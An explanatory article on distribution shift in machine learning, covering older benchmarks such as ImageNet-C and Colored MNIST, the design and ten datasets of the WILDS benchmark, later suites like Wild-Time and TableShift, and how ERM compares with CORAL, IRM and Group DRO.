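# The WILDS benchmark and the case for retiring older distribution-shift benchmarks

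## Distribution shift and the older tests for it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later given, in a test or in use. It is common because developers rarely have examples from every hospital, country or year in which a model will have to work. It also tends to lower accuracy, sometimes by a lot. Researchers study it with benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with a fixed way of scoring. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) made *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets whose shifts come from real applications, partly because they thought the benchmarks then in common use did not reflect such shifts well. It depends a good deal on how a benchmark produces its shift whether it still measures what its makers wanted, and this is now a question for parts of WILDS as well as for the older benchmarks.

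### One distribution, and a camera that breaks the assumption

Standard training and testing assume that all examples are independent draws from a single probability distribution. Write X for an input (a photo, say) and Y for its label (the species in the photo). The assumption is then that the training set, the test set and the cases the model will face in use all come from the same P(X, Y). Ordinary training makes sense on these terms. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): choose the model f that minimises the average error on the n training examples,

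(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on one example. Given enough data for the size of the model, this average should come close to the error on new draws, and a test set that the model has not seen serves as a check. Few people believe the assumption literally. In a dialogue at the end of *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a student recalls hearing Professor Ghahramani call it "the big lie in machine learning".

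In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much worse an image classifier performs at locations absent from its training data. They used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras, triggered by heat or motion, that biologists use to monitor animals. They trained the classifier on images taken on even-numbered days at ten of 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from odd-numbered days at the same ten locations and on images from nine new locations. It misclassified 19.06% of the animal images at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal reduced these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

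The region and the species were the same throughout, so neither explains the gap. The overall mix of species was also similar between the familiar and the new locations, and Beery and colleagues conclude that it probably does not account for the loss, although the mix varies from camera to camera. The remaining explanations are the background, the lighting and the camera itself. The classifier had apparently learned features of the ten locations as well as of the animals. Moving to another part of the world is harder still. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy in a new region sometimes collapses, both because the backgrounds differ and because some species never occurred in training. Researchers are still working on the problem; for example, *WildIng* (2026) tests its method on camera-trap images from the African savanna and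 the American Southwest.

### Domains, groups and what can change

Test images from the familiar cameras are in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the same source as the training data. Images from the new cameras are out-of-distribution (OOD). A domain is a group of data points from one source, such as a camera, a hospital, a country or a single user. Koh and colleagues give each domain d its own distribution P_d and describe the training data as a mixture of them, Σ q_d P_d, where the weight q_d is the share of domain d. The test data are a mixture with different weights.

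The task is domain generalisation if none of the test domains appear in training, as with the new cameras. The usual score is average accuracy on these unseen domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training, but in a different proportion. For example, a land-use classifier may learn from many satellite images of the Americas and far fewer of Africa, but its users may want it to work equally well in both.

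The usual score for subpopulation shift is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) explain the reasoning in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The future proportions of the groups may be unknown, but accuracy on any mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it is lowest when the mixture contains only the worst group. A model with 60% worst-group accuracy therefore cannot fall below 60% overall when the proportions change, as long as the distribution within each group stays the same.

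Groups matter most when the training data contain a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that may not hold in other data. One example is a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. The crowd workers who wrote the training sentences tended to use words like "never" and "nobody" in the contradictions. A model can do well on average by relying on those words but miss contradictions that lack them.

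Distribution shifts also differ in which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. This distribution, P(X, Y), factors into P(X)·P(Y|X) or P(Y)·P(X|Y). In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same, as when a coyote appears in front of an unfamiliar bush. The label frequencies P(Y) can also change, as when coyotes are common at one camera and rare at the next but look the same at both. Finally, P(Y|X) can change, so that the best answer for the same input is different. These categories overlap somewhat, because by Bayes' rule a change in label frequencies usually changes P(Y|X) for ambiguous inputs too.

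How well a training method can do depends partly on whether the shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), or the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X). When people label images by looking at them, P(Y|X) is often stable, and *Invariant Risk Minimization* concedes in its dialogue that ERM then has a great chance of succeeding, given sufficient data and a large enough model. But when the input is an X-ray and the label comes from a biopsy, P(Y|X) may vary from place to place.

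### How the older benchmarks produce their shifts

Many of the older benchmarks are derived from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, or from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Several others are best known through DomainBed, a testbed of seven multi-domain image datasets introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). DomainBed holds out one domain at a time, trains models on the rest and tests them on the held-out domain.

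| Benchmark | Source of the shift | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Software adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage to ImageNet photos | Inputs |
| Colored MNIST (in DomainBed) | Software colours digits so that colour predicts the label in training and the opposite label at test | Relation between input and label |
| Waterbirds | Software pastes cut-out birds onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird in training | Proportions of bird–background groups |
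| CelebA | Researchers split unaltered celebrity photos by hair colour and gender; blond men are rare | Proportions of hair–gender groups |
| Rotated MNIST (in DomainBed) | Software turns digits by 0 to 75 degrees, with one domain per angle | Inputs |
| PACS (in DomainBed) | Seven classes appear as photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches | Inputs |
| VLCS (in DomainBed) | Five classes come from four existing photo collections with different habits of selection | Inputs |
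| Office-Home (in DomainBed) | 65 classes appear as art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photos | Inputs |
| DomainNet (in DomainBed) | 345 classes appear in six styles, from quick drawings and infographics to real photos | Inputs |
| Terra Incognita (in DomainBed) | Ten classes of animal photos come from four camera-trap locations | Inputs and label frequencies |
| ImageNetV2 | Researchers repeat ImageNet's collection procedure to get new photos | Inputs, slightly |
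| ImageNet-R | Annotators select paintings, cartoons, embroidery and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes | Inputs |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Hand-drawn sketches of all the ImageNet classes take the place of photos | Inputs |
| ImageNet-A | Researchers keep photos that a standard ImageNet network gets wrong | Inputs, by selection |
| ObjectNet | Crowd workers photograph household objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | Inputs |

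Colored MNIST is unusual among DomainBed's seven datasets because the domain changes the true mapping from image to label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the other six, the domain changes the images but probably not this mapping. To construct Colored MNIST, *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives digits 0 to 4 a provisional label of 0 and digits 5 to 9 a label of 1. It then flips each label with probability 0.25, so the shape of the digit can predict the final label at most 75% of the time. Finally, it colours each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

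A model that used only colour would score about 85% in training, higher than any model that reads only the digits, but 10% at test. Small networks trained with ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, while a network given only greyscale images scored 73.0% at test. Using colour lowers ERM's training error because the designers made colour a better predictor of the training labels than the digits.

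*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) simplifies the example by replacing the image with two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. The ERM solution is wrong 90% of the time once the correlation between colour and label flips. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), by contrast, constructs a variant in which the spurious colour correlation comes from the selection of examples and P(Y|X) stays the same, so the shift is purely a covariate shift.

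Waterbirds and CelebA both test how a model handles groups that are rare in its training data. Waterbirds uses a synthetic shift, which is created by deliberately altering data. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, placing 95% of training waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. At those proportions, a model could get every such bird wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. CelebA has a natural shift, which is present in the data as collected. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.

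In both datasets, high average accuracy hides much lower accuracy on the worst group. Standard ERM networks reached 97.3% average accuracy on the Waterbirds test set but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, they reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

ImageNet-C is also synthetic, but it is designed for breadth. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) apply 15 types of corruption at five severities each. (They also supply one extra type for each of their four categories, which is presumably why some later papers count 19.) They discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to test how a network handles corruptions it has not seen. To score a network, they sum its error rates over the five severities of each corruption, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network,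 and average the ratios over the 15 types.

On that scale, AlexNet scores 100 and ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scores 76.7. Much of the improvement reflects fewer errors on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error first, they found negligible change from AlexNet to the ResNets. Later researchers address the same concern by measuring effective robustness, which is OOD accuracy above what a model's ID accuracy predicts.

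ImageNetV2 contains a distribution shift that its makers tried to avoid. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test photos from Flickr, the original source, using images from a similar period and giving crowd workers the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The researchers considered three explanations. Chance couldn't explain the drop, since a test set of that size measures accuracy to within about one point. Years of tuning on the old test set would have hurt the newest models most, but those models kept their lead. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two distributions, and when the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. Details of how people filter photos can therefore cause a shift large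 enough to undo about five years of progress.

ImageNet-R deliberately collects the kinds of images that ImageNet excluded. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." For ImageNet-R, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) describes searching Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", after which crowd workers picked out the images that did show lighthouses. The dataset has 30,000 images in 200 classes. It omits the other ImageNet classes partly because some objects, such as radiators, are harder to find in art than others, such as strawberries, and partly because it would be unreasonable to expect annotators to distinguish a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier. ImageNet-Sketch has over 50,000 images and keeps all the ImageNet classes. *Can Biases in ImageNet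 Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) regards it as a subset of ImageNet-R in terms of content.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced PACS in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because they thought the popular benchmarks of the time, including VLCS, were too easy. Those benchmarks contained only photos, and a plain deep network trained on the pooled training domains matched or beat the purpose-built methods. PACS includes sketches and paintings, which also gave researchers a better reason to study generalization across domains, since developers can usually get more photos but some styles of art are scarce. Li and colleagues checked that the domains in their 9,991 images were further apart than those in VLCS, measured both by a network's internal features and by the accuracy lost across domains.

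Four years later, *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (2021) raised a similar objection to part of PACS. It attributed a simple baseline's high accuracy on the photo domain to the photos' resemblance to ImageNet, on which the network had been pretrained. The scores in DomainBed fit that explanation. Its ERM networks, also pretrained on ImageNet, reached 97.8% accuracy when photos were the held-out domain and 79.1% when sketches were. Photos might also be easier to recognise, and these scores alone cannot separate the two effects.

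### What it means to retire a benchmark

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) defines deprecation as avoiding a benchmark when evaluating current and future models. Partial deprecation repairs or drops the faulty components and keeps the rest, while full deprecation still allows authorised research and archiving. The paper describes a deprecated benchmark as one that people should not trust for a particular purpose. Retiring a benchmark therefore means no longer treating its scores as evidence of progress, whether or not people can still download the data. Colored MNIST, for example, could be retired as a measure of readiness for deployment but still be useful as a laboratory exercise.

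The question matters in practice because researchers still use these datasets. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) includes ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C among its tests, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C.

Critics make four complaints about older distribution-shift benchmarks. First, pixel noise, coloured digits and jumps from cartoons to photos may be so unlike real deployment shifts that progress on them does not carry over. Second, test data that were once out-of-distribution may no longer be, because a model's pretraining data can contain plenty of similar material even if the test images themselves are absent. Third, a shift may not reveal the failure it was meant to reveal, for example if a model that relies on a spurious feature also does well on the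 test data. Fourth, a benchmark may be saturated, with scores so high that it no longer separates good models from better ones. On Rotated MNIST, for example, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz already got 98.0% from plain ERM in 2020.

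## What WILDS contains and what it was designed to measure

WILDS grew out of the complaint that the shifts in older benchmarks are too artificial. Koh and colleagues argued that robustness to one kind of shift does not necessarily carry over to another. They cited networks that were robust to image corruptions but not to photos from a different dataset, and a training method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. These cases show that transfer can fail, but not how often. They also give reason to doubt that robustness transfers between two real shifts, such as a shift between hospitals and a shift in satellite images. WILDS therefore includes many datasets, so that researchers can check whether a general-purpose method works consistently across them.

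Koh and colleagues meant WILDS to complement the older benchmarks. They described synthetic shifts as "controllable, targeted, and convenient to work with" and noted that training on artificially blurred images can improve accuracy on photos that really are blurry. But they denied that good scores on such benchmarks are enough to expect a method to work in deployment. Retiring the older benchmarks altogether would go further than they proposed.

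They also tried to define what makes a benchmark realistic. They treated the data, the task (with its metric) and the split between training and test as parts that can each be more or less realistic, independently. Suppose someone trains a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and tests it only at night. The photos and the task are real, but the split is implausible because any serious developer would include night photos in the training set. On this view, many of the older object-recognition benchmarks have realistic photos but unrealistic splits.

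Datasets with more realistic shifts already existed, but the older ones were mostly small by modern standards, and many others belonged to specialists in fields such as medicine and ecology and were awkward for outsiders to use. Much of the work on WILDS therefore consisted of adapting the specialists' datasets. The team made new splits and wrote software that downloads the data and scores every model in the same way.

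### Three conditions for inclusion

WILDS includes only datasets with a split that substantially lowers the performance of standard models. The team measured the drop with ordinary ERM training and left out several candidates. A 2021 post on the Stanford AI Lab blog mentions driving, policing and computational biology as areas where the drops were small or had causes other than the shift. Requiring a substantial drop makes WILDS useful for developing methods, since methods for handling a shift are needed only where it does harm. But because the datasets were selected this way, the average drop on WILDS is not an estimate of how much real shifts typically lower performance.

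The second condition was real-world relevance. Koh and colleagues chose the splits and metrics with experts in each application and kept them consistent with earlier work in the field. They intended each test set, whether it consists of new hospitals or later years, to reflect how people would use the model.

Koh and colleagues call the remaining condition "potential leverage". No model can generalise to arbitrary shifts, so a fair benchmark has to contain some information that a good method could use to learn to handle the shift. WILDS provides this through training data from several domains, with each example labelled by domain and often accompanied by other metadata. For example, a method could use the camera labels in the wildlife dataset to identify visual features that depend on the camera and ignore them.

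The leverage condition probably makes the collection include some kinds of shift more than others. Koh and colleagues point out that many shifts in medicine change the relation between input and label, for example when a hospital abruptly alters a clinical procedure. Older records seem to contain little that could prepare a model for such a change, so a dataset built around one might fail the condition even though the problem is common.

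### Mixtures of domains

For domains d with distributions P_d, the training and test mixtures are

P_train = Σ q_d^train P_d  and  P_test = Σ q_d^test P_d.

The weights in each mixture are non-negative and sum to one. The individual P_d stay fixed, and a distribution shift is a change in the weights. Let R_d(f) be the average error of a model f on domain d. Its error on the test distribution is then

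R_test(f) = Σ q_d^test R_d(f),

so the difficulty of the problem depends on which of these R_d the training data allow one to estimate.

In subpopulation shift, every domain that appears at test also appears in training, so one can estimate each relevant R_d from the training data, though perhaps from few examples. The main unknown is the test weights, which is why performance is measured by worst-group accuracy.

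In domain generalisation, q_d^train is zero whenever q_d^test is positive, so the training data give no direct estimate of R_d for any test domain. A method can succeed only if the training and test domains are related, which the equations don't guarantee and which depends on how the dataset was built. For the wildlife dataset, the team assigned cameras to the training and test sets at random, so the 243 training cameras are a fair sample of the kind of camera in the test set. For the tumour dataset, it chose the most visually distinctive hospital as the test set. Both count as domain generalisation, but the tumour dataset requires more extrapolation.

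The hybrid cases combine new domains with a concern for particular subpopulations. The clearest example is the land-use dataset FMoW, where a domain is a pair (year, region). The test years never occur in training, so the pairs are disjoint, but all five regions occur in both. The score is the lowest accuracy over the regions, computed on images from the new years:

score(f) = min over regions r of the accuracy of f on test images from r.

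Five of the ten datasets are pure domain generalisation (iWildCam2020, Camelyon17, RxRx1, OGB-MolPCBA and GlobalWheat), four are hybrids (FMoW, PovertyMap, Amazon and Py150), and only CivilComments is pure subpopulation shift. CivilComments fits the formalism a little loosely because it groups comments by the identities they mention, such as "Muslim" or "female", and one comment can belong to several groups.

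Training methods may use the domain labels in all of these settings. At test time the label is usually unavailable or of little use. For example, the label "hospital five" doesn't help a model much if its training data included no slides from that hospital.

### The ten datasets

The domain and example counts in this table come from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021). The example counts include only labelled examples, across all splits.

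| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain | Domains | Examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | Camera-trap photo | One of 182 classes (animal species or "empty") | Camera | 323 | 203,029 | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Patch of a tissue slide | Tumour or no tumour | Hospital | 5 | 455,954 | Average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | One of 1,139 genetic treatments | Experimental batch | 51 | 125,510 | Average accuracy |
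| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecule, as a graph | Results of 128 biochemical assays | Molecular scaffold (a cluster of similar structures) | 120,084 | 437,929 | Average precision, averaged over assays |
| GlobalWheat | Overhead photo of a wheat field | Boxes around the wheat heads | Imaging session (place, time and sensor) | 47 | 6,515 | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Identities mentioned | 16 | 448,000 | Worst-group accuracy |
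| FMoW | Satellite image | One of 62 types of building or land use | Year and region | 16 × 5 | 141,696 | Worst-region accuracy |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image with 8 channels | Index of household assets | Country, and urban or rural | 23 × 2 | 19,669 | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Amazon | Product review | One to five stars | Reviewer | 3,920 | 539,502 | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer |
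| Py150 | Python code | Next token | Code repository | 8,421 | 150,000 | Accuracy on class and method names |

The figure of 523,846 images sometimes given for FMoW is the size of the colour-image version of the source dataset, from which WILDS takes a subset.

WILDS uses several metrics other than plain accuracy because accuracy can reward the wrong behavior. About a third of the iWildCam2020 images contain no animal, so a model that always answered "empty" would be right about a third of the time. Macro F1 would give that model a low score. The F1 score for a species combines the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct with the share of the actual animals it finds. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over species, so the rare species, which conservationists care about most, count as much as the common ones.

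PovertyMap has a similar problem. Towns are richer than the countryside throughout the dataset, so a model can achieve a high overall correlation with wealth largely by telling the two apart. WILDS therefore computes the correlation separately for urban and rural places and reports the lower one. Py150 measures accuracy on the names of classes and methods because earlier research found that programmers mainly want help with these, and average accuracy would mostly reflect punctuation and other common tokens. The Amazon metric follows a practice from federated learning, in which a model trains across many users' devices and researchers commonly report accuracy for the users it serves badly as well as the average.

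The CivilComments data come from a competition that scored models with a complicated weighted combination of measures. After talking to the dataset's makers, Koh and colleagues replaced it with the lowest accuracy across groups, where each group is either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities. They acknowledge that this treats wrongly flagging a comment and missing a toxic one as equally bad, which a real platform might not.

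The datasets also differ widely in how much a method can learn from the training data about differences between domains. OGB-MolPCBA has more than 40,000 scaffolds in its training set, while Camelyon17 has three hospitals. In RxRx1, each of the 33 training batches repeats the same experimental design with nearly all the same treatments, so a method can compare the same treatment across batches to isolate the effect of the batch. A method that needs many domains may therefore have a fair chance of working on some WILDS datasets and almost none on others.

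### Camelyon17: a new hospital

Camelyon17 tests whether a model that detects breast cancer in lymph-node tissue still works on slides from a hospital it has never seen. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan the tissue. Earlier work on similar data suggests that staining is the main source of variation.

The slides come from a 2017 competition in which entrants had to give a diagnosis for each patient. Its training and test sets both contained slides from the same five Dutch hospitals, so it did not test for a shift between hospitals. Pathologists outlined the tumours in only 50 of its 1,000 slides, ten from each hospital. Koh and colleagues cut these 50 slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels and discarded patches that were mostly background. A patch counts as tumour if at least one pixel in its central 32 by 32 square lies in tumour tissue. It counts as normal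 if that square contains no tumour and is at least 20% normal tissue.

They then split the patches by hospital:

| Split | Source | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 slides from three hospitals | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same 30 slides | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | 10 slides from a fourth hospital | 34,904 |
| OOD test | 10 slides from a fifth hospital | 85,054 |

Researchers can use data from the fourth hospital to choose settings, such as the learning rate, on a shift that resembles the one in the test, without using data from the test hospital. There is no in-distribution (ID) test set because Koh and colleagues reasoned that nobody would in practice have labels for a random sample of patches from a slide but not for the rest.

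A training method may use the hospital and slide each patch comes from. Specialised techniques that vary the colours of training images had already closed the gap between hospitals on a variant of this dataset, so allowing them freely could have hidden whether a general-purpose method works. Koh and colleagues therefore planned two leaderboard tracks. The first bans colour-specific techniques and networks pretrained on ImageNet or other data, while the second allows both. Koh and colleagues also ask for results from ten random seeds instead of the usual three, because test accuracy varies a lot between otherwise identical runs.

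The metric is average accuracy over patches. Pathologists often use more complex measures computed on whole slides, but a single slide image can be several gigabytes and tumour patches are much rarer than normal ones. To make the dataset easier to use, the team balanced it so that half the patches in every split contain tumour. A model that always gives the same answer then scores 50%, so plain accuracy is a reasonable measure.

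These choices make Camelyon17 a cleaner experiment but less like clinical practice. A hospital would presumably use any stain correction that worked, and less than half of its tissue would be cancerous. The test data also come from a single hospital, which the team chose because its slides looked different. A low score is good evidence that a model can fail at a new hospital, but weak evidence of how it would do at a typical one.

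### FMoW: later years and five regions

In FMoW, a model identifies the type of building or land use in a satellite image, such as a shopping mall, a road bridge or a school. The images come from Functional Map of the World, a collection that covers more than 200 countries between 2002 and 2018. Governments and aid organisations could use such models to track development or deforestation. They would train a model on past images and apply it to new ones, and would want it to work in places with little data as well as in places with a lot.

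The split by time follows from this use. The training set has 76,863 images from before 2013. The OOD validation set has 19,915 images from 2013 to 2015, and the OOD test set has 22,108 from 2016 onwards. The ID validation and test sets each have about 11,000 images from before 2013. The training, validation and test images come from different locations, so a model cannot score well by memorizing buildings from the training set. The original dataset groups images of the same place into a sequence, but WILDS treats each image as a separate example.

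Every split contains images from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, but the numbers are very unequal, with the fewest from Africa and Oceania. Average accuracy over all images would mostly reflect the regions with the most data, and it could rise even as accuracy in Africa fell. The official score is therefore accuracy in the region where the model is least accurate. Koh and colleagues also report the average, to measure how well the model performs on images from later years separately from differences between regions.

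A method may use the exact time and coordinates of each training image as well as its year and region. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings and infrastructure may change gradually, so a method could learn the direction of change and extrapolate. It might also transfer knowledge between regions with similar economies. The default network is pretrained on ImageNet, which the stricter Camelyon17 track does not allow.

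In FMoW, the mix of categories and the satellites change as well as the appearance of buildings. Recreational facilities make up a smaller share of the images from Africa, and single residential units a much larger one. New satellites also come into use over time, including WorldView-3, which started operating in 2014. Koh and colleagues checked whether performance fell sharply when it arrived and found a gradual decline instead. FMoW is realistic partly because these changes happen together, but this also makes it impossible to tell from a model's score alone which of them it failed to handle.

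### From seven datasets to ten

WILDS began with seven datasets, which Sagawa (2020) announced in *WILDS v1.0 Release* on 14 December 2020. These were all the datasets in the table except Py150, GlobalWheat and RxRx1. Version 1.1 added Py150, which extended the collection to computer code.

The same version also changed some of the existing datasets. The WILDS team said in its announcement that it wanted to bring training time below ten hours on one graphics processor for most datasets, and that some of the changes would disrupt experiments already under way. The Amazon dataset, for example, shrank from 1,400,382 reviews by 7,642 users in the first version of the paper to 539,502 reviews by 3,920 users later. Scores from the first months of WILDS may therefore not be comparable with later scores on a dataset of the same name.

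Version 1.2 added GlobalWheat and RxRx1 in July 2021 (Sagawa, 2021, *WILDS v1.2 Release + ICML Announcement*). GlobalWheat introduced a new type of task, in which the model draws boxes around objects. That December, the team added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets without changing the labelled data or the metrics (Koh, 2021, *WILDS v2.0 Release*).

### Later suites: change over time, and tables

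Later benchmarks have applied much the same plan to areas that WILDS covers thinly. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi et al., 2022) concentrates on shifts over time. Pang Wei Koh and Chelsea Finn worked on both benchmarks. Wild-Time keeps the mixture formula but replaces domains with timestamps, without assuming that anything changes from one timestamp to the next. Like WILDS, it requires natural shifts and a substantial loss of performance. It also requires the loss to build up gradually, because a model has a better chance of extrapolating a trend than of predicting a sudden break.

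Wild-Time has five datasets and six tasks:

- **Yearbook:** classify the gender of American high-school students from portraits taken between 1930 and 2013.
- **FMoW-Time:** classify land use in the WILDS satellite images, now split by time only.
- **MIMIC-IV:** predict from hospital records whether a patient will die in hospital or, as a separate task, return within 15 days.
- **HuffPost:** assign news headlines to categories.
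- **arXiv:** assign preprints to research fields by their titles.

The main evaluation trains a model on all data up to a fixed date and tests it on everything after. It reports the average performance over later timestamps and the worst performance at any one of them. The second evaluation imitates a company that keeps updating its model. At each timestamp, the model is trained on the new data and then tested on the next few timestamps. Under both procedures, performance fell by about 20% on average from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data. Yao and colleagues tried 13 existing training approaches, and none of those designed for robustness or continual learning was substantially better than empirical risk minimization (ERM).

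Some Wild-Time tasks are further from deployment than the WILDS criteria would suggest. In Yearbook, the fixed split trains on portraits from before 1970 and tests on the following decades. Accuracy falls from 97.99% to 79.50%, which shows how changing fashions can hurt a classifier. But a developer would be unlikely to stop collecting photos in 1970 and use the model for another 40 years, so the procedure with regular updates is more realistic here.

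WILDS has no tabular datasets, in which each row is a person or case and each column a recorded fact, although banks, hospitals and governments routinely use such data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) provides 15 tabular tasks. All are yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days or whether a borrower will repay a loan. The shifts are between schools, regions, types of insurance and similar groups. As in WILDS, a dataset qualified only if well-tuned standard models lost accuracy under the shift. The losses range from 1.25 percentage points, for predicting income in another region of the United States, to 34.49 points, for predicting whether pupils at other schools will answer their next question correctly.

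TableShift relaxes the WILDS condition on leverage by including five tasks with only one training domain. Methods that find patterns shared by several domains cannot run on these tasks. Gardner and colleagues included the tasks because many real problems also have only one training domain.

None of the 19 methods compared, which included decision-tree ensembles, neural networks and techniques built for robustness, consistently beat the standard models. Some robustness techniques narrowed the gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but also lowered ID accuracy. OOD accuracy rose roughly in line with ID accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81. Together, ID accuracy and the change in label frequencies accounted for 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy.

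This last figure may partly reflect how accuracy depends on the frequency of each outcome. Suppose 90% of borrowers in the training population repay their loans, but only 60% in the test population do. A model that predicts repayment for everyone drops from 90% to 60% accuracy without having learned anything misleading about individual borrowers. A large gap in TableShift can therefore arise because outcomes in the test population are harder to predict, as well as because the model relied on the wrong features. Techniques designed for changes in label frequencies did not remove the relationship in Gardner and colleagues' experiments.

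## Comparing training methods on WILDS and DomainBed

Robustness techniques did poorly on Wild-Time and TableShift, as they had earlier on WILDS itself. Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three methods designed for distribution shift, and none clearly beat it except on CivilComments. Scores in comparisons like this depend on the tuning, the network's starting weights and the rule for choosing among trained models, as well as on the idea behind each method.

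### What CORAL, IRM and Group DRO change

Unlike ERM, the three alternatives use the domain labels. As before, R_d(f) is the average error of a model f on domain d, measured here on the training examples. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its features, and a final linear layer turns the features into a prediction.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty for features that are distributed differently in different domains. If μ_d and C_d are the mean and the covariance matrix of the features in domain d, CORAL minimises, up to scaling,

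average error + λ Σ (‖μ_d − μ_e‖² + ‖C_d − C_e‖²),

where the sum runs over pairs of domains d and e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On Camelyon17, this discourages features that reflect one hospital's stain. It can also do harm. If one domain really contains more of some class than another, accurate features should differ between the two, and the penalty works against them.

IRM (invariant risk minimisation) is the method proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. It penalises features for which the best final layer differs between domains. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour deserves more weight in one training domain than in the other, so relying on it incurs a penalty. Enforcing this condition exactly is hard. The practical version multiplies the network's output by a number w and checks whether any domain's error would improve if w moved away from 1:

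Σ_d [R_d(f) + λ (∂R_d(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)²].

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average error with the error on the worst domain:

minimise over f the maximum over d of R_d(f).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each domain and raises that weight while the error on the domain is high. This suits subpopulation shift, but in domain generalisation it protects only against high error on the worst training domain, which may have little in common with a new domain.

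### Results on WILDS

Koh and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate for ERM and generally reused them for the other methods. They then tried three values of λ for CORAL and four for IRM, and left Group DRO's step size at its default. Reusing the settings saves a lot of computing, but it favours ERM if the other methods need different ones.

The table gives each dataset's official metric. The first column of scores shows how well ERM does without the shift, and the other columns give scores on the OOD test set.

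| Dataset | ERM, ID | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 63.3 | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
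| PovertyMap | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

(The ID score for GlobalWheat comes from a slightly smaller comparison, in which ERM's OOD score was 49.6.)

The ID column needs careful reading. Researchers usually measure the effect of a shift by comparing accuracy on new data from the training domains with accuracy on the test domains, but the test domains may be harder. Where they could, Koh and colleagues instead trained a second model on a mixture that included some data from the test domains and scored both models on those domains. On FMoW, worst-region accuracy is 58.3% on images from the training years and 32.3% on later ones, a drop of 26 points. The model trained on the mixture scores 48.6% on the later images, so by this measure the shift lowers accuracy by about 16 points.

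Apart from CivilComments, the only improvement over ERM is CORAL's 1.8-point gain on iWildCam2020, where ERM's own score has a standard deviation of 1.3 between runs. Many of the losses are much larger. IRM does worst on iWildCam2020 and RxRx1. For iWildCam2020, Koh and colleagues suspect this is because the usual estimate of IRM's penalty can be too low when domains are small.

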